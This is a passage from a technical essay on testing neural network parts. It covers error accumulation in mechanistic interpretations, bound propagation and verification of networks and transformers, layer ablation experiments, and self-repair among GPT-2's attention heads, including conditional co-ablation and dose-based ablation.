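The requirement that ψ imply φ′ is easy to overlook. A stretch can end without an accident but with the plane near the edge of the taxiway. If engineers measured the next stretch only from the centre line, the low error rate they found wouldn't apply to that plane. When the requirement holds, the rule works even if accidents in the two stretches aren't independent, because the second rate covers every situation the plane can be in after the first stretch.

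TaxiNet also shows why each set of conditions needs its own rate. It estimated the plane's direction correctly for 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. Watson and colleagues calculated that a plane that almost certainly starts on the centre line has a worst-case accident probability of 0.030 over two bright stretches and 0.551 over two dark ones. Pooling all the images gave 0.307, which is far from either.

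These figures come from a model in which TaxiNet's errors are independent of one another, given the plane's position and the light. A smear on the lens that caused the same wrong estimate 20 times in a row would break that assumption.

### Four checks on an explanation of a network

The parts of a network are steps in a calculation. Interpretability researchers sometimes describe a whole network as a series of steps that people can follow, and then have to show that the description is right. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out what they need to check.

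Suppose the network has steps t₁ to tₙ, and the researcher describes them as h₁ to hₙ. The network's steps pass vectors to each other, while the description's steps pass things like lists of words. To compare them, the researcher needs an *abstraction map* α, which turns a vector into the corresponding item in the description, and a *concretisation map* γ, which turns an item back into a vector the network can use.

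Palumbo and colleagues then state four conditions, which they call axioms. Two concern single components, and two concern a prefix, their term for everything up to a given depth.

| | One component | Everything up to step i |
|---|---|---|
| Compare internal states | *Component equivalence*: given the network's own state before step i, translated by α, hᵢ produces the translation of the network's next state. | *Prefix equivalence*: h₁ to hᵢ, run from the original input, produce the translation of the network's state after step i. |
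| Compare final outputs | *Component replaceability*: putting hᵢ in place of step i leaves the network's output unchanged. | *Prefix replaceability*: putting h₁ to hᵢ in place of the first i steps leaves the network's output unchanged. |

Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from a stated distribution. A researcher checks this by counting failures on test inputs. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate, so a condition that never fails on 80,000 inputs still has a reported error rate of 0.0000374.

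Component equivalence resembles a unit test in which hᵢ is the specification and the network's own states are the inputs, while prefix equivalence resembles an integration test.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose every component has an error rate of at most e in the component equivalence test. Let qᵢ be the probability that the description has gone wrong after i steps.

After one step, q₁ is at most e, because the first component is also the first prefix. Now suppose that for some input the description still matches the network after i steps. The next component, hᵢ₊₁, then receives exactly what its own test gave it. If it passes that test for this input, the description also matches after i + 1 steps. A mismatch after i + 1 steps therefore requires either a mismatch after i steps or a failure of component i + 1. The probability that at least one of two things happens is at most the sum of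 their probabilities, so

qᵢ₊₁ ≤ qᵢ + e, and therefore qᵢ ≤ i × e

If each component's failures are independent of earlier mismatches, the description matches with probability at least (1 − e)ⁱ, which is better. For e = 0.01:

| Components | Highest possible error rate | Guaranteed agreement | Guaranteed agreement if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 97% | 97% |
| 96 | 0.96 | 4% | 38% |
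| 100 | 1.00 | 0% | 37% |

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. A researcher who described each layer with 99 percent accuracy could guarantee almost nothing about the accuracy of the whole description. To guarantee 99 percent overall, each layer's error rate could be at most about 0.01 percent. Showing that for one layer would take about 29,000 test inputs with no failures.

The worst case occurs when every component fails on different inputs. If all 96 instead fail on the same 1 percent of inputs, the description is right on the other 99 percent. The component scores are identical in the two cases, so we can't tell from them which case applies. We can tell with a prefix test, which takes little compute. But it tests the assembled description directly, so its result isn't inferred from the parts.

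Replaceability has no such bound, even a weak one. In an invented example, a network's first step turns every input into 5 or −5, and its second step answers "yes" if that number is positive and "no" otherwise. A researcher wrongly describes the first step as giving 2 or −2, and the second as answering "yes" only if the number is above 3. Replacing either step alone with the researcher's version changes no answers, because 2 is positive and 5 is above 3. Replacing both turns every "yes" into a "no", because 2 is not above 3.

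The single replacements don't reveal the mistake because the real second step gives the same answer for 2 and 5. If every step were invertible, so that different input states always produced different output states, an unchanged answer would prove that the internal state was unchanged. Palumbo and colleagues show that the bound i × e then holds again, provided that each γ exactly reverses its α. Language models include steps that aren't invertible. For example, choosing one token from 50,257 scores discards nearly all the information in the scores.

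Researchers who use ablation and activation patching also judge a part by the network's final output, so much of the evidence about the insides of language models has the same weakness. Parallel parts that do the same job can mask each other's faults in a similar way.

### When errors don't simply add up

The total error rate is never more than the sum of the parts' error rates, but other measures of error may lack this property. *Causal abstraction* studies when a simple model of causes and effects fairly represents a more detailed one, and researchers use it to judge explanations of neural networks. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) gives an example in which someone simplifies a model twice. By a common measure of the difference between probability distributions, the two simplifications have errors of 0.39 and 0.22, which add up to 0.61, but the total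 error in examples of this kind can be arbitrarily large. With a measure designed so that the total never exceeds the sum, the errors are 0.20 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37.

A simplified model can be accurate about each part of a system and still be wrong about the whole. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) describes a model in which X affects Y and Y affects Z. A simplified version can have zero error for the effect of X on Y and zero error for the effect of Y on Z, and still be wrong about the effect of X on Z. The experimenter measures each effect with a separate intervention, and the two measurements don't show how the effects combine.

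*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves that the total error is at most the sum of the individual errors, provided that the interventions used to test each level match those that the neighbouring level would produce. This resembles the TaxiNet requirement that each stretch begin where the previous one can end. In general, a test of a part counts towards a result about the whole only if it covers the inputs that part will receive from the others.

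When results about the parts are only approximate, later parts can magnify small errors. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose that an explanation of a network should let a reader reconstruct each component's behaviour to within a tolerance ε. They state that the behaviour of the whole then follows, which is true when ε is zero but otherwise depends on the components. If each of ten components in a row can double any difference in its input, an error of ε in each can grow to 1,023ε by the end.

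Gauderis and colleagues also warn that if a researcher divides the network in the wrong places, the description of each part can be correct and still not help explain the whole. They suspect that the boundaries between layers are often the wrong places to divide it, because some known mechanisms span several layers.

### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues tried their four checks on a small transformer that they had trained themselves. Its task was 2-SAT, in which one has to decide whether a set of either-or conditions can all be true at once. An example is

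(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)

Each bracket is a clause. This formula is satisfiable, because setting x₁ to true makes both clauses true. The formulas in the experiment had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 ways to assign true and false. The model had two layers, with one attention head in the first and four in the second. After training on 1.2 million formulas, it gave the right answer for 99.76 percent of new ones.

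By studying where the attention heads looked and when the neurons were active, the researchers arrived at a description with three steps:

- *Parse.* The first layer turns the row of tokens into a list of ten clauses.
- *Evaluate.* In the second layer's MLP block, 34 of the 512 neurons check whether the formula is true under particular assignments.
- *Combine.* The output layer answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active, which is a logical OR.

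They then damaged the description on purpose. After the parsing step, they gave each clause a 1 percent chance of being replaced with a random clause. With ten clauses per formula, this spoiled nearly 10 percent of the formulas. The table gives the error rates for the two equivalence checks before and after the damage.

| Step | Component alone, original | Component alone, damaged | Cumulative, original | Cumulative, damaged |
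|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | 0.0000374 | 0.0942 | 0.0000374 | 0.0955 |
| Evaluate | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.212 |
| Combine | 0.00433 | 0.00433 | 0.0128 | 0.0315 |

The component scores for the evaluating and combining steps did not change, because their tests use the real network's states as inputs and so never received the spoiled clauses. But the cumulative score for the complete description rose from 0.0128 to 0.0315. A researcher who checked only the last step's component score would have missed the damage.

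The same table shows that the worst-case bound is much too pessimistic. Adding the three original component scores gives a bound of about 0.19 on the error rate of the complete description, but the measured rate was 0.0128. Most of the errors arose in the evaluating step, and the combining step corrected them. The evaluating step produces 34 true-or-false values, and a single wrong value counts as a failure. But the combining step takes the OR of these values, so if several are true, changing one to false doesn't affect the result. This correction works less well for unsatisfiable formulas, where a single wrong "true" is enough to change the answer.

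A better score for a part can go with a worse result for the whole. A second, simpler description of the 34 neurons was worse at predicting which of them would be active, with an error rate of 0.309 instead of 0.182. Yet the complete description built on it matched the model's answers more often, with a disagreement rate of 0.0029 instead of 0.0128.

The translations between vectors and descriptions also affect the results. The researchers counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5, but gave active neurons a value of 2 when they put their description of the neurons back into the network. This changed the network's answer for about 1 percent of formulas, compared with about 25 percent without the boost. In a second case study, they checked Neel Nanda and colleagues' earlier description of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The description passed perfectly when they treated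 internal states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead compared one intermediate result rounded to one decimal place, the error rate was 100 percent. A pass therefore means little unless the researcher states how coarse the comparison was.

Both networks are tiny, and each does a single task with a known right answer. Palumbo and colleagues also sketched how to apply the checks to a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that predicts which of two people's names should come next in a sentence. They did not carry out the full evaluation because the published description of the circuit omits how the model combines the outputs of several heads that do the same job, and the second line of the argument depends on these connections between the parts.

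## Layers

For layers, nobody has to work out how the parts connect. Each layer passes the updated residual stream to the next, and no other route leads from the text to the prediction. If L₁ to L₁₂ are the layers of GPT-2 small, the whole model is

scores = U(L₁₂(… L₂(L₁(E(text))) …))

where E turns the tokens into vectors and U turns the final vectors into scores for the next token. This equation is exact, so there is no error rate to estimate.

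A layer has a definite interface. It takes in 768 numbers at each token position and returns 768, and the same input always gives the same output. Nothing elsewhere in the network can interfere with a layer while it runs, whereas car engineers have to build this kind of isolation with memory partitions. Layers therefore look like the most clearly separated units inside a trained network.

### No correct output, and no independent inputs

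A layer is hard to test because nobody can state what it should return. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), a paper on circuits with provable guarantees, gives the standard form of the question that verification tools answer. The user describes a range of inputs to the network and a set of unsafe outputs, but nothing about any layer, and the tool decides whether any of those inputs leads to one of those outputs.

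Even a full specification of the network's answers would not determine what each layer should return. In a simple network, an engineer could double every number that one layer returns and halve the weights that the next layer applies to them. This would change the vectors between the two layers without changing any of the network's answers. There is therefore no single correct set of intermediate vectors, because infinitely many sets are compatible with correct answers.

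Realistic inputs for testing a layer are also hard to obtain, because they come only from the earlier layers and change when those layers change. *Hopscotch* (2025) is a method for skipping attention blocks, which changes the distribution of inputs to the next layer. To compensate, it adds four trainable scaling factors to each layer.

### Passing bounds from layer to layer

Formal verifiers make up for the missing specification by computing, for each layer, a range that contains all its possible outputs. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, starts from the permitted inputs, such as all images whose pixels differ only slightly from a given photograph's, and keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network.

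A layer mostly computes weighted sums. To find the highest possible value of a sum, the verifier takes the highest value of each input that has a positive weight and the lowest value of each input that has a negative weight. For the lowest possible value, it does the reverse. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and the verifier applies it to both values. It continues in this way, layer by layer, to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network labels every permitted image a stop sign.

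This reasoning is sound if, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) puts the condition, each computed range contains all the true outputs. But the range may also contain outputs that never occur. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1. One layer copies it twice, so that h₁ = x and h₂ = x, and the next layer outputs h₁ − h₂. The true output is always 0. The intervals for h₁ and h₂ are both [−1, 1], so the verifier calculates

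highest output = 1 − (−1) = 2

lowest output = −1 − 1 = −2

Both first-layer intervals are exact, but the output interval is still too wide, at [−2, 2]. Bounding h₁ and h₂ separately ignores the link between them, so it allows h₁ = 1 together with h₂ = −1, which no x can produce. A verifier using these bounds could not prove that the output is below 1, even though it is.

Keeping a formula for each number, instead of a separate interval, solves this problem. A *zonotope*, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it, describes every number in a layer as a constant plus multiples of the same few variables. Here h₁ and h₂ are both x, so h₁ − h₂ is 0. This method is exact for weighted sums.

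ReLU is harder because its graph has a bend. When its input z may be anything from −1 to 1, a verifier can enclose the graph between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, for any α from 0 to 1

This is a *linear relaxation*. Suppose the first layer in the example applies ReLU to both copies of x. The true output is still 0, while intervals now give [−1, 1]. Linear bounds with α = ½ give

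h₁ − h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½

and, by the same argument, a lowest value of −½. With α = 0 or α = 1 they do no better than intervals, so the best verifiers search for good slopes. They also split problems into cases. For x above 0, ReLU changes nothing, and for x below 0 it always returns 0. In each case the bend is gone and the verifier obtains exactly 0. The number of cases can double with every neuron whose input might have either sign, however, and GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons.

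Transformers add a further difficulty, because attention multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. Call them q and k. If q is at least q₀ and k is at most k₁, then (q − q₀)(k₁ − k) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

qk ≤ k₁q + q₀k − q₀k₁

The right-hand side has no product of q and k, so the verifier can pass it on like any other linear bound. The opposite ends of the two ranges give a second bound of the same kind. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, blend the two bounds and adjust the mix until the proof succeeds or time runs out. They tested this on ten small transformers that classify reviews as favourable or not, varying the vector for one word. With one layer, the method proved about as much as an earlier single-bound method. With six layers, the variation it could prove harmless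 was up to 3.6 times as large. A better bound matters more in a deeper network because each layer widens the ranges it receives.

Methods that appear to give tighter bounds don't always certify more inputs. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested recurrent models such as Mamba on documents with synonyms swapped in. A hybrid of intervals and linear bounds certified 9 to 48 percent of documents, while plain intervals certified 38.5 to 59 percent.

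### What verifiers can now prove

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

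Most of the problems ask whether a network's answer survives small changes to one input:

| Networks | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box of sentence vectors gets the same class |
| ACAS Xu, for aircraft | 13,000 each | The advice is acceptable over stated ranges of five inputs |
| Vision transformers with 2 or 3 layers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel |
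| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The label survives small pixel changes |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and all of 150,528 pixel values |

VGG16 has slightly more parameters than GPT-2 small, so size is not the only obstacle to verification. To make verification feasible, the transformers were kept tiny, with fewer layers and attention heads, and their usual normalisation step was replaced. These transformers label only about 60 percent of images correctly.

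The sentence classifiers are the most similar to a chatbot. One of them detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and the proof covers only the computation after that step. It applies to a box around the vectors of known paraphrases, so it doesn't cover a new paraphrase whose vector falls outside the box.

The proposers also selected the problems behind the winner's 94 percent, with time limits and perturbation sizes to suit. A benchmark by Kaulen gives a better idea of how many ordinary inputs a proof can cover. It uses classifiers trained so that a verifier can prove they are robust. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network labelled 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0 percent against changes of 2/255 per pixel. For a network of the same design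 and changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 percent labelled correctly and 35.5 percent certified.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner returned one. Even when a proof is correct, its guarantee holds only in small regions around individual inputs, according to the University of York guidance.

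Deep networks can exhaust a verifier's memory. One way to avoid this is to cut the network into groups of layers and give each group a contract. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* introduces a tool, CoVeNN, that finds the contracts automatically. In a small example, the property to prove is that the network's first output is higher than its second. CoVeNN cuts the network in two and first calculates that the two numbers at the cut lie within [−5, 5] and [−10, 10]. These ranges are too wide to prove the property. Sampling suggests that the true ranges are nearer [−2, 2] and [−4, 4], so CoVeNN picks ranges in between and runs an ordinary verifier to try to prove them. The verifier can't prove those ranges, but it does prove [−4, 4] and [−7, 7]. When its inputs lie within these ranges, the second half of the network provably has the property.

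CoVeNN proved 95 of 140 properties across seven networks, with 20 properties per network. The two leading verifiers, which worked on whole networks, proved 14 and 11. The deepest network had 110 layers, and CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties by splitting it into only three pieces. But that network had just 706,000 parameters, and all seven networks processed images.

### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

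Researchers can test the layers of a large language model by removing them and seeing what the model still does. The residual stream makes this easy. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), deleting a layer means replacing its output with its input, so the stream passes through unchanged. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) describes a swap, which replaces one layer's output with another's.

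By 2024, researchers had concluded that language models can work without a surprising number of their layers. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) cites two papers from that year, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* and *ShortGPT: Layers in Large Language Models are More Redundant Than You Expect*. Later experiments have complicated this conclusion.

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed the layers of several models one at a time, including Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have 80 layers each. It measured the effect on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In models that normalise the residual stream before each computation, as most do, removing one of the first few layers pushed perplexity above 10,000, which makes the model useless. In a model with the normalisation placed differently,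 removing deeper layers did more damage. Which layers a model can do without therefore depends partly on its architecture.

The effect of removing a layer also depends on which other layers are missing. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval).

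| Eight layers skipped | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No two adjacent | 94% | 60% |
| Adjacent layers allowed | 40% | 8% |

The two selections contain different layers, so adjacency may not be the only cause. Still, whether the model can work well without eight layers depends on which eight are removed, and a model can lose much of its programming ability while keeping nearly all its mathematical ability.

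*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) edited the weights of layers 16 to 24 of a Llama model, first one layer at a time and then all nine together. The single edits each lowered the GSM8K score by 4.9 to 21.2 points, 99.5 points in total, while the joint edit lowered it by 34.3. One might expect the damage to add up if each layer had its own job. Some overlap is unavoidable, however, because several edits may make the model fail the same question, which counts only once in the joint score. Later layers may also compensate for a change to an earlier one (self-repair), which makes it even harder to infer a layer's importance from a single edit.

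Some changes to layers even improve performance. In vision-language models, *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) found layers that interfere with particular tasks. Zeroing one of them raises the score, but zeroing a second adds little or nothing. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) ran a block of four middle layers twice without retraining, and the model did better on simple reasoning tasks, even though the block had never received its own output in training. This fits the idea that middle layers refine the stream in similar ways better than the idea that each layer does a separate task. However, models trained to loop through the same layers were less tolerant of swaps than an ordinary model, so this flexibility also depends on training.

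Like other ablations, these experiments produce measurements rather than pass-or-fail results, because none of them starts with a statement of what the layer should do.

### A layer's bounds as a step in a proof

The bounds that verifiers compute are more useful because the assume-guarantee rule can chain them. The proven bounds on one layer's outputs become the assumption about the next layer's inputs, and repeating this through the last layer can prove that the final scores stay within a safe set. A single bound, such as "this number stays between −4 and 4", doesn't support a claim about the whole system, because whether 4 is harmless depends on the later layers.

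The boxes also differ from the specification of `dose` in where their limits come from. The limit of 1,000 mg came from a medical requirement, so an output of 1,200 would be a fault. CoVeNN's limit of 4 came from the network itself, so if a retrained layer returned 5, the engineer would compute new boxes and try the proof again. Once a proof exists, though, its boxes can serve as specifications. An engineer who retrains one layer can check whether the new version still maps the old input box into the old output box. If it does, the rest of the proof stands, so checking that layer alone shows that the proven property still holds for the whole network.

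*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proposes verifying each layer of a language model separately, then checking that its output set fits inside the next layer's input box. If it doesn't fit, developers could tighten the bounds with more computing time, enlarge the next box, or retrain the layer until its outputs fit.

Ladner and Althoff have so far verified only individual layers, comparing parts of GPT-2 with simpler networks meant to explain them. Verifiers can't yet carry bounds through the full model, so they built each layer's input set from recorded activations instead of proved bounds. At layer 6 of GPT-2, that set was about five times too small to link the proofs for individual layers into a chain. Better verifiers would solve only part of the problem, because no verifier can prove a model robust where it isn't. When Ladner and Althoff replaced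 a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21 percent of cases.

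## Attention heads

Researchers can describe some of GPT-2's attention heads in one line, such as "copies the name it attends to", but they cannot do this for its layers. Such a description is close to a specification because it implies which outputs would be wrong. Heads therefore look like better candidates for unit testing than layers.

### What a head computes

A head computes where to read and what to write, and each step has its own matrix of learned weights. At position i, the head first computes a score for every position j up to and including i:

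xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the residual-stream vectors at each position. The head converts the scores into its attention weights, Aᵢⱼ, and adds this to the stream at position i:

Aᵢ₁ W_OV x₁ + Aᵢ₂ W_OV x₂ + … + Aᵢᵢ W_OV xᵢ

W_QK determines which positions the head reads from, and W_OV determines what it writes as a result. Anyone can see which words a head read from by printing the attention weights for a sentence, which is a large part of why people assign specific functions to heads.

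The best-known type of attention head is the *induction head*. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head raises the score of "Potter" as the next token. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains that this takes two heads in successive layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Potter" also contains information about "Harry". At the second "Harry", the induction head attends to that position and copies "Potter". The same two steps work for any repeated pair of tokens, even a meaningless one.

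*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests induction heads on synthetic token sequences. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

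An attention head has a clear boundary, but its function can be hard to define, and one function may be spread over several heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls the original definition of an induction head "a bit vague", since researchers had given the name to a cluster of behaviours that tended to occur together. Most heads have no accepted description. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite a study that failed to interpret more than 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2. They also trained a substitute for a model's attention layers, made of thousands of simpler heads that each write in a single direction. About a quarter of these simpler heads did work that the original model spreads over several heads.

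### The name-mover heads of GPT-2 small

The most thoroughly studied heads belong to a small grammatical task, *indirect object identification* (IOI). The model has to continue sentences like this one:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 sentences. They measured performance by the *answer margin*, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averaged 3.56.

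GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and *Interpretability in the Wild* traces this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this information to turn later heads' attention away from "John". Three *name-mover* heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counted from zero), then attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction. Two *negative name-movers*, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to.

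Wang and colleagues tested each head's copying separately. They took the residual stream at a name's position early in the network, multiplied it by the head's W_OV, and converted the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The head passed if the name was among the top five tokens. Each of the three name-movers passed on more than 95 percent of 1,000 samples, while an average head passed on less than 20 percent.

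This test has a clear criterion for passing and can be run without any other head. But it covers only half of the head's job, because it assumes the head attends perfectly to the name. In the running model, earlier heads largely determine which name a name-mover attends to. The test vectors also came from just after the first MLP block, and by layer 9 many other components have added to the residual stream.

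An attention head that performs its known function may also perform others. In the IOI task, induction heads help signal that "John" has already appeared, a role that would be hard to predict from the "Harry Potter" example.

### Testing a head by ablation

The copying test doesn't show whether the model depends on the head, so researchers also ablate the head and measure how far the answer margin falls. Wang and colleagues found that replacing outputs with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on a head's average output. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place but removes which name it is.

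An ablation also needs a comparison, since removing any few heads may do some harm. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, removed groups of heads and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size. The attention pattern alone turned out to be poor evidence of a head's function. At one point in a model's training, a group of heads attended sharply to the preceding token, but ablating them gave no sign that the model depended on them. Xu also found heads that the model depended on well before their characteristic pattern had formed.

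Even a careful ablation can make important heads look unimportant. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name-movers, the heads that copy the answer, from GPT-2 small. On IOI sentences, the margin fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 in the intact model.

The explanation is that eight *backup* heads, which Wang and colleagues had already identified, copy the right name much more strongly when the name-movers are missing. The table shows the sum of the falls in the margin when the heads are removed one at a time, and the fall when they are removed together.

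| Heads removed | Separate falls, added | Fall when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. For random groups of eleven heads, the two amounts are approximately equal.

### Self-repair

This compensation is an example of self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers and found that other layers made up for the loss.

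Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text by replacing the output of one head at a time. They compared what the head itself added to the correct token's logit with how far that logit fell after the replacement. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from one token to the next. Sometimes the rest of the model overcorrected, and the prediction improved without the head.

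Some of the repair happens without any other head or neuron changing. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If a head's output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, removing the head shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. For example, if the remaining parts add 3 to the correct token's logit and the stream shrinks by 5 percent, their contribution rises to about 3.16. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 percent of the repair of a head's direct contribution to this rescaling.

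### Why removing one head at a time can fail

Two heads that can each produce the answer "Paris" on their own, as in the earlier example, form an OR gate, whose output is 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. Let q be the signal from the name-movers and a the signal from a backup:

output = q + (1 − q)a

| Name-movers (q) | Backup (a) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
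| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so a tester who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. The model still did well on the IOI task when they removed any one block after the first, but failed when they removed all of them.

Gong and colleagues prove a stronger point by adding a third head to this gate, with the same activity as the backup but no connection to the output. In the intact model, removing either the backup or this irrelevant head changes nothing. The output's sensitivity to a slight change in each head's activity doesn't distinguish them either. It is 1 − q for the backup, which is zero while the name-movers work, and always zero for the irrelevant head. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can therefore give identical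 results on every such single-part test of the intact model.

### Conditional co-ablation

Their remedy, *conditional co-ablation*, is to test each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed. Let S be the set of main heads, here the three name-movers, and let z stand for the model's logits, with a subscript for whatever is missing. The score of another head u is

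score(u) = size(z_S − z_S,u) − size(z_intact − z_u)

The first term measures how much removing u changes the output when S is gone, and the second measures the same effect when S is present. "Size" is a squared measure of change that gives more weight to changes in likely tokens. In the OR gate, the backup scores 1 − 0 = 1 and the irrelevant head scores 0.

Gong and colleagues scored the 141 other heads of GPT-2 small in this way and checked whether the eight known backups ranked near the top. They report the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head; guessing would give 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, while the best standard score computed on the intact model reached 0.665. When they instead removed three different heads, chosen to do similar damage to the model, the probability fell to about 0.40, so the method depends on removing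 the right set.

Only eight of the 141 heads are known backups, and the method's top eight included only four of them, which makes the figure of 0.941 less impressive. The other four heads it chose may also take part in the repair, so Gong and colleagues ran a further check. They removed the name-movers together with the method's top eight, and compared the result with removing the name-movers and the known backups. The answer margins differed by 0.99 on average, which is not much better than the 1.24 they found with eight random heads in place of the method's choices.

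The proof also doesn't describe these particular backups very well. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name-movers, and this reached 0.93 without any ablation. The proof doesn't apply to this method because it compares heads with each other instead of measuring each one separately. The real backups can evidently be detected in the intact model.

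### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that these parts always counteract the main signal in proportion to its strength, rather than switching on when something fails. When a researcher removes the signal, the counteracting effect disappears too, and this looks like repair.

To test the idea, they weakened a signal by degrees. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the verdict, and the researchers called these the core. They then set the core to a chosen dose λ of its normal signal:

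- At λ = +1, the core has its usual value for the statement.
- At λ = 0, it has the value halfway between the statement's and the partner's, so it no longer distinguishes true from false.
- At λ = −1, it has the partner's value.

At each dose, they measured how much a later component r contributed to the correct verdict. These components are smaller than heads. Each is a single neuron or a single direction in which a head or MLP block writes. The proposed law is

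E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

own_r is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ_r measures how strongly the component responds to the core. A component is a *relay*, which passes the signal on, if its γ_r is positive, and a *counterweight* if its γ_r is negative.

For one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma, own_r is −0.33 on true statements and γ_r is −0.73. According to the fitted line, it contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the signal is gone, and +0.40 when the signal is inverted. A researcher who compared only the first two states would see the contribution rise by 0.73 and might call the neuron a backup, but on this account it follows the same rule in all three states.

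Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose these components because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. They fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict the results at two others, λ = ½ and λ = −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model, and a slightly curved line predicted these results even better. The experiment therefore shows that the response is smooth and roughly linear, but not that it is exactly linear. The response flattens out beyond λ = −1.

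The dose scale also shows what an ordinary ablation does. If m is the midpoint between the core's two values and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's, setting the core to v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

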